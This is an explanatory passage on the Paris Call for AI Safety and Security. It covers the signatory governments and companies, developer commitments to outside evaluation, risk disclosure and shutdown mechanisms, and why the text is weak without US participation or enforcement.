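On 9 November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a more detailed agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither of the main rivals signed it. The Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) lists ten companies that also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the governments that endorsed it, but NTV's list, which came from the Canadian prime minister's office, does not.

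*Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, gives the fullest account of the commitments. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their advanced models, to disclose known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting the models down. The evaluations would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and the signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a common database. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

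Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign the declaration, which is not binding. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would "never work" without regulators to follow it up.

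So far, the Paris Call therefore does almost nothing to restrain rivals. But if OpenAI lets outsiders examine its models and can shut them down quickly, an accident at OpenAI becomes less likely or less damaging, whether or not DeepSeek does the same. The missing American signature matters here too, because the US government has the most direct power over OpenAI and Anthropic and has not promised to enforce the commitments.

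A shutdown mechanism also works only on models that the developer runs, so Mistral's promise cannot cover copies of the many models whose weights it has published. Google and Meta are not part of the international Paris Call, but they are among the six companies that promised the White House that they would have internal standards and outside auditors.
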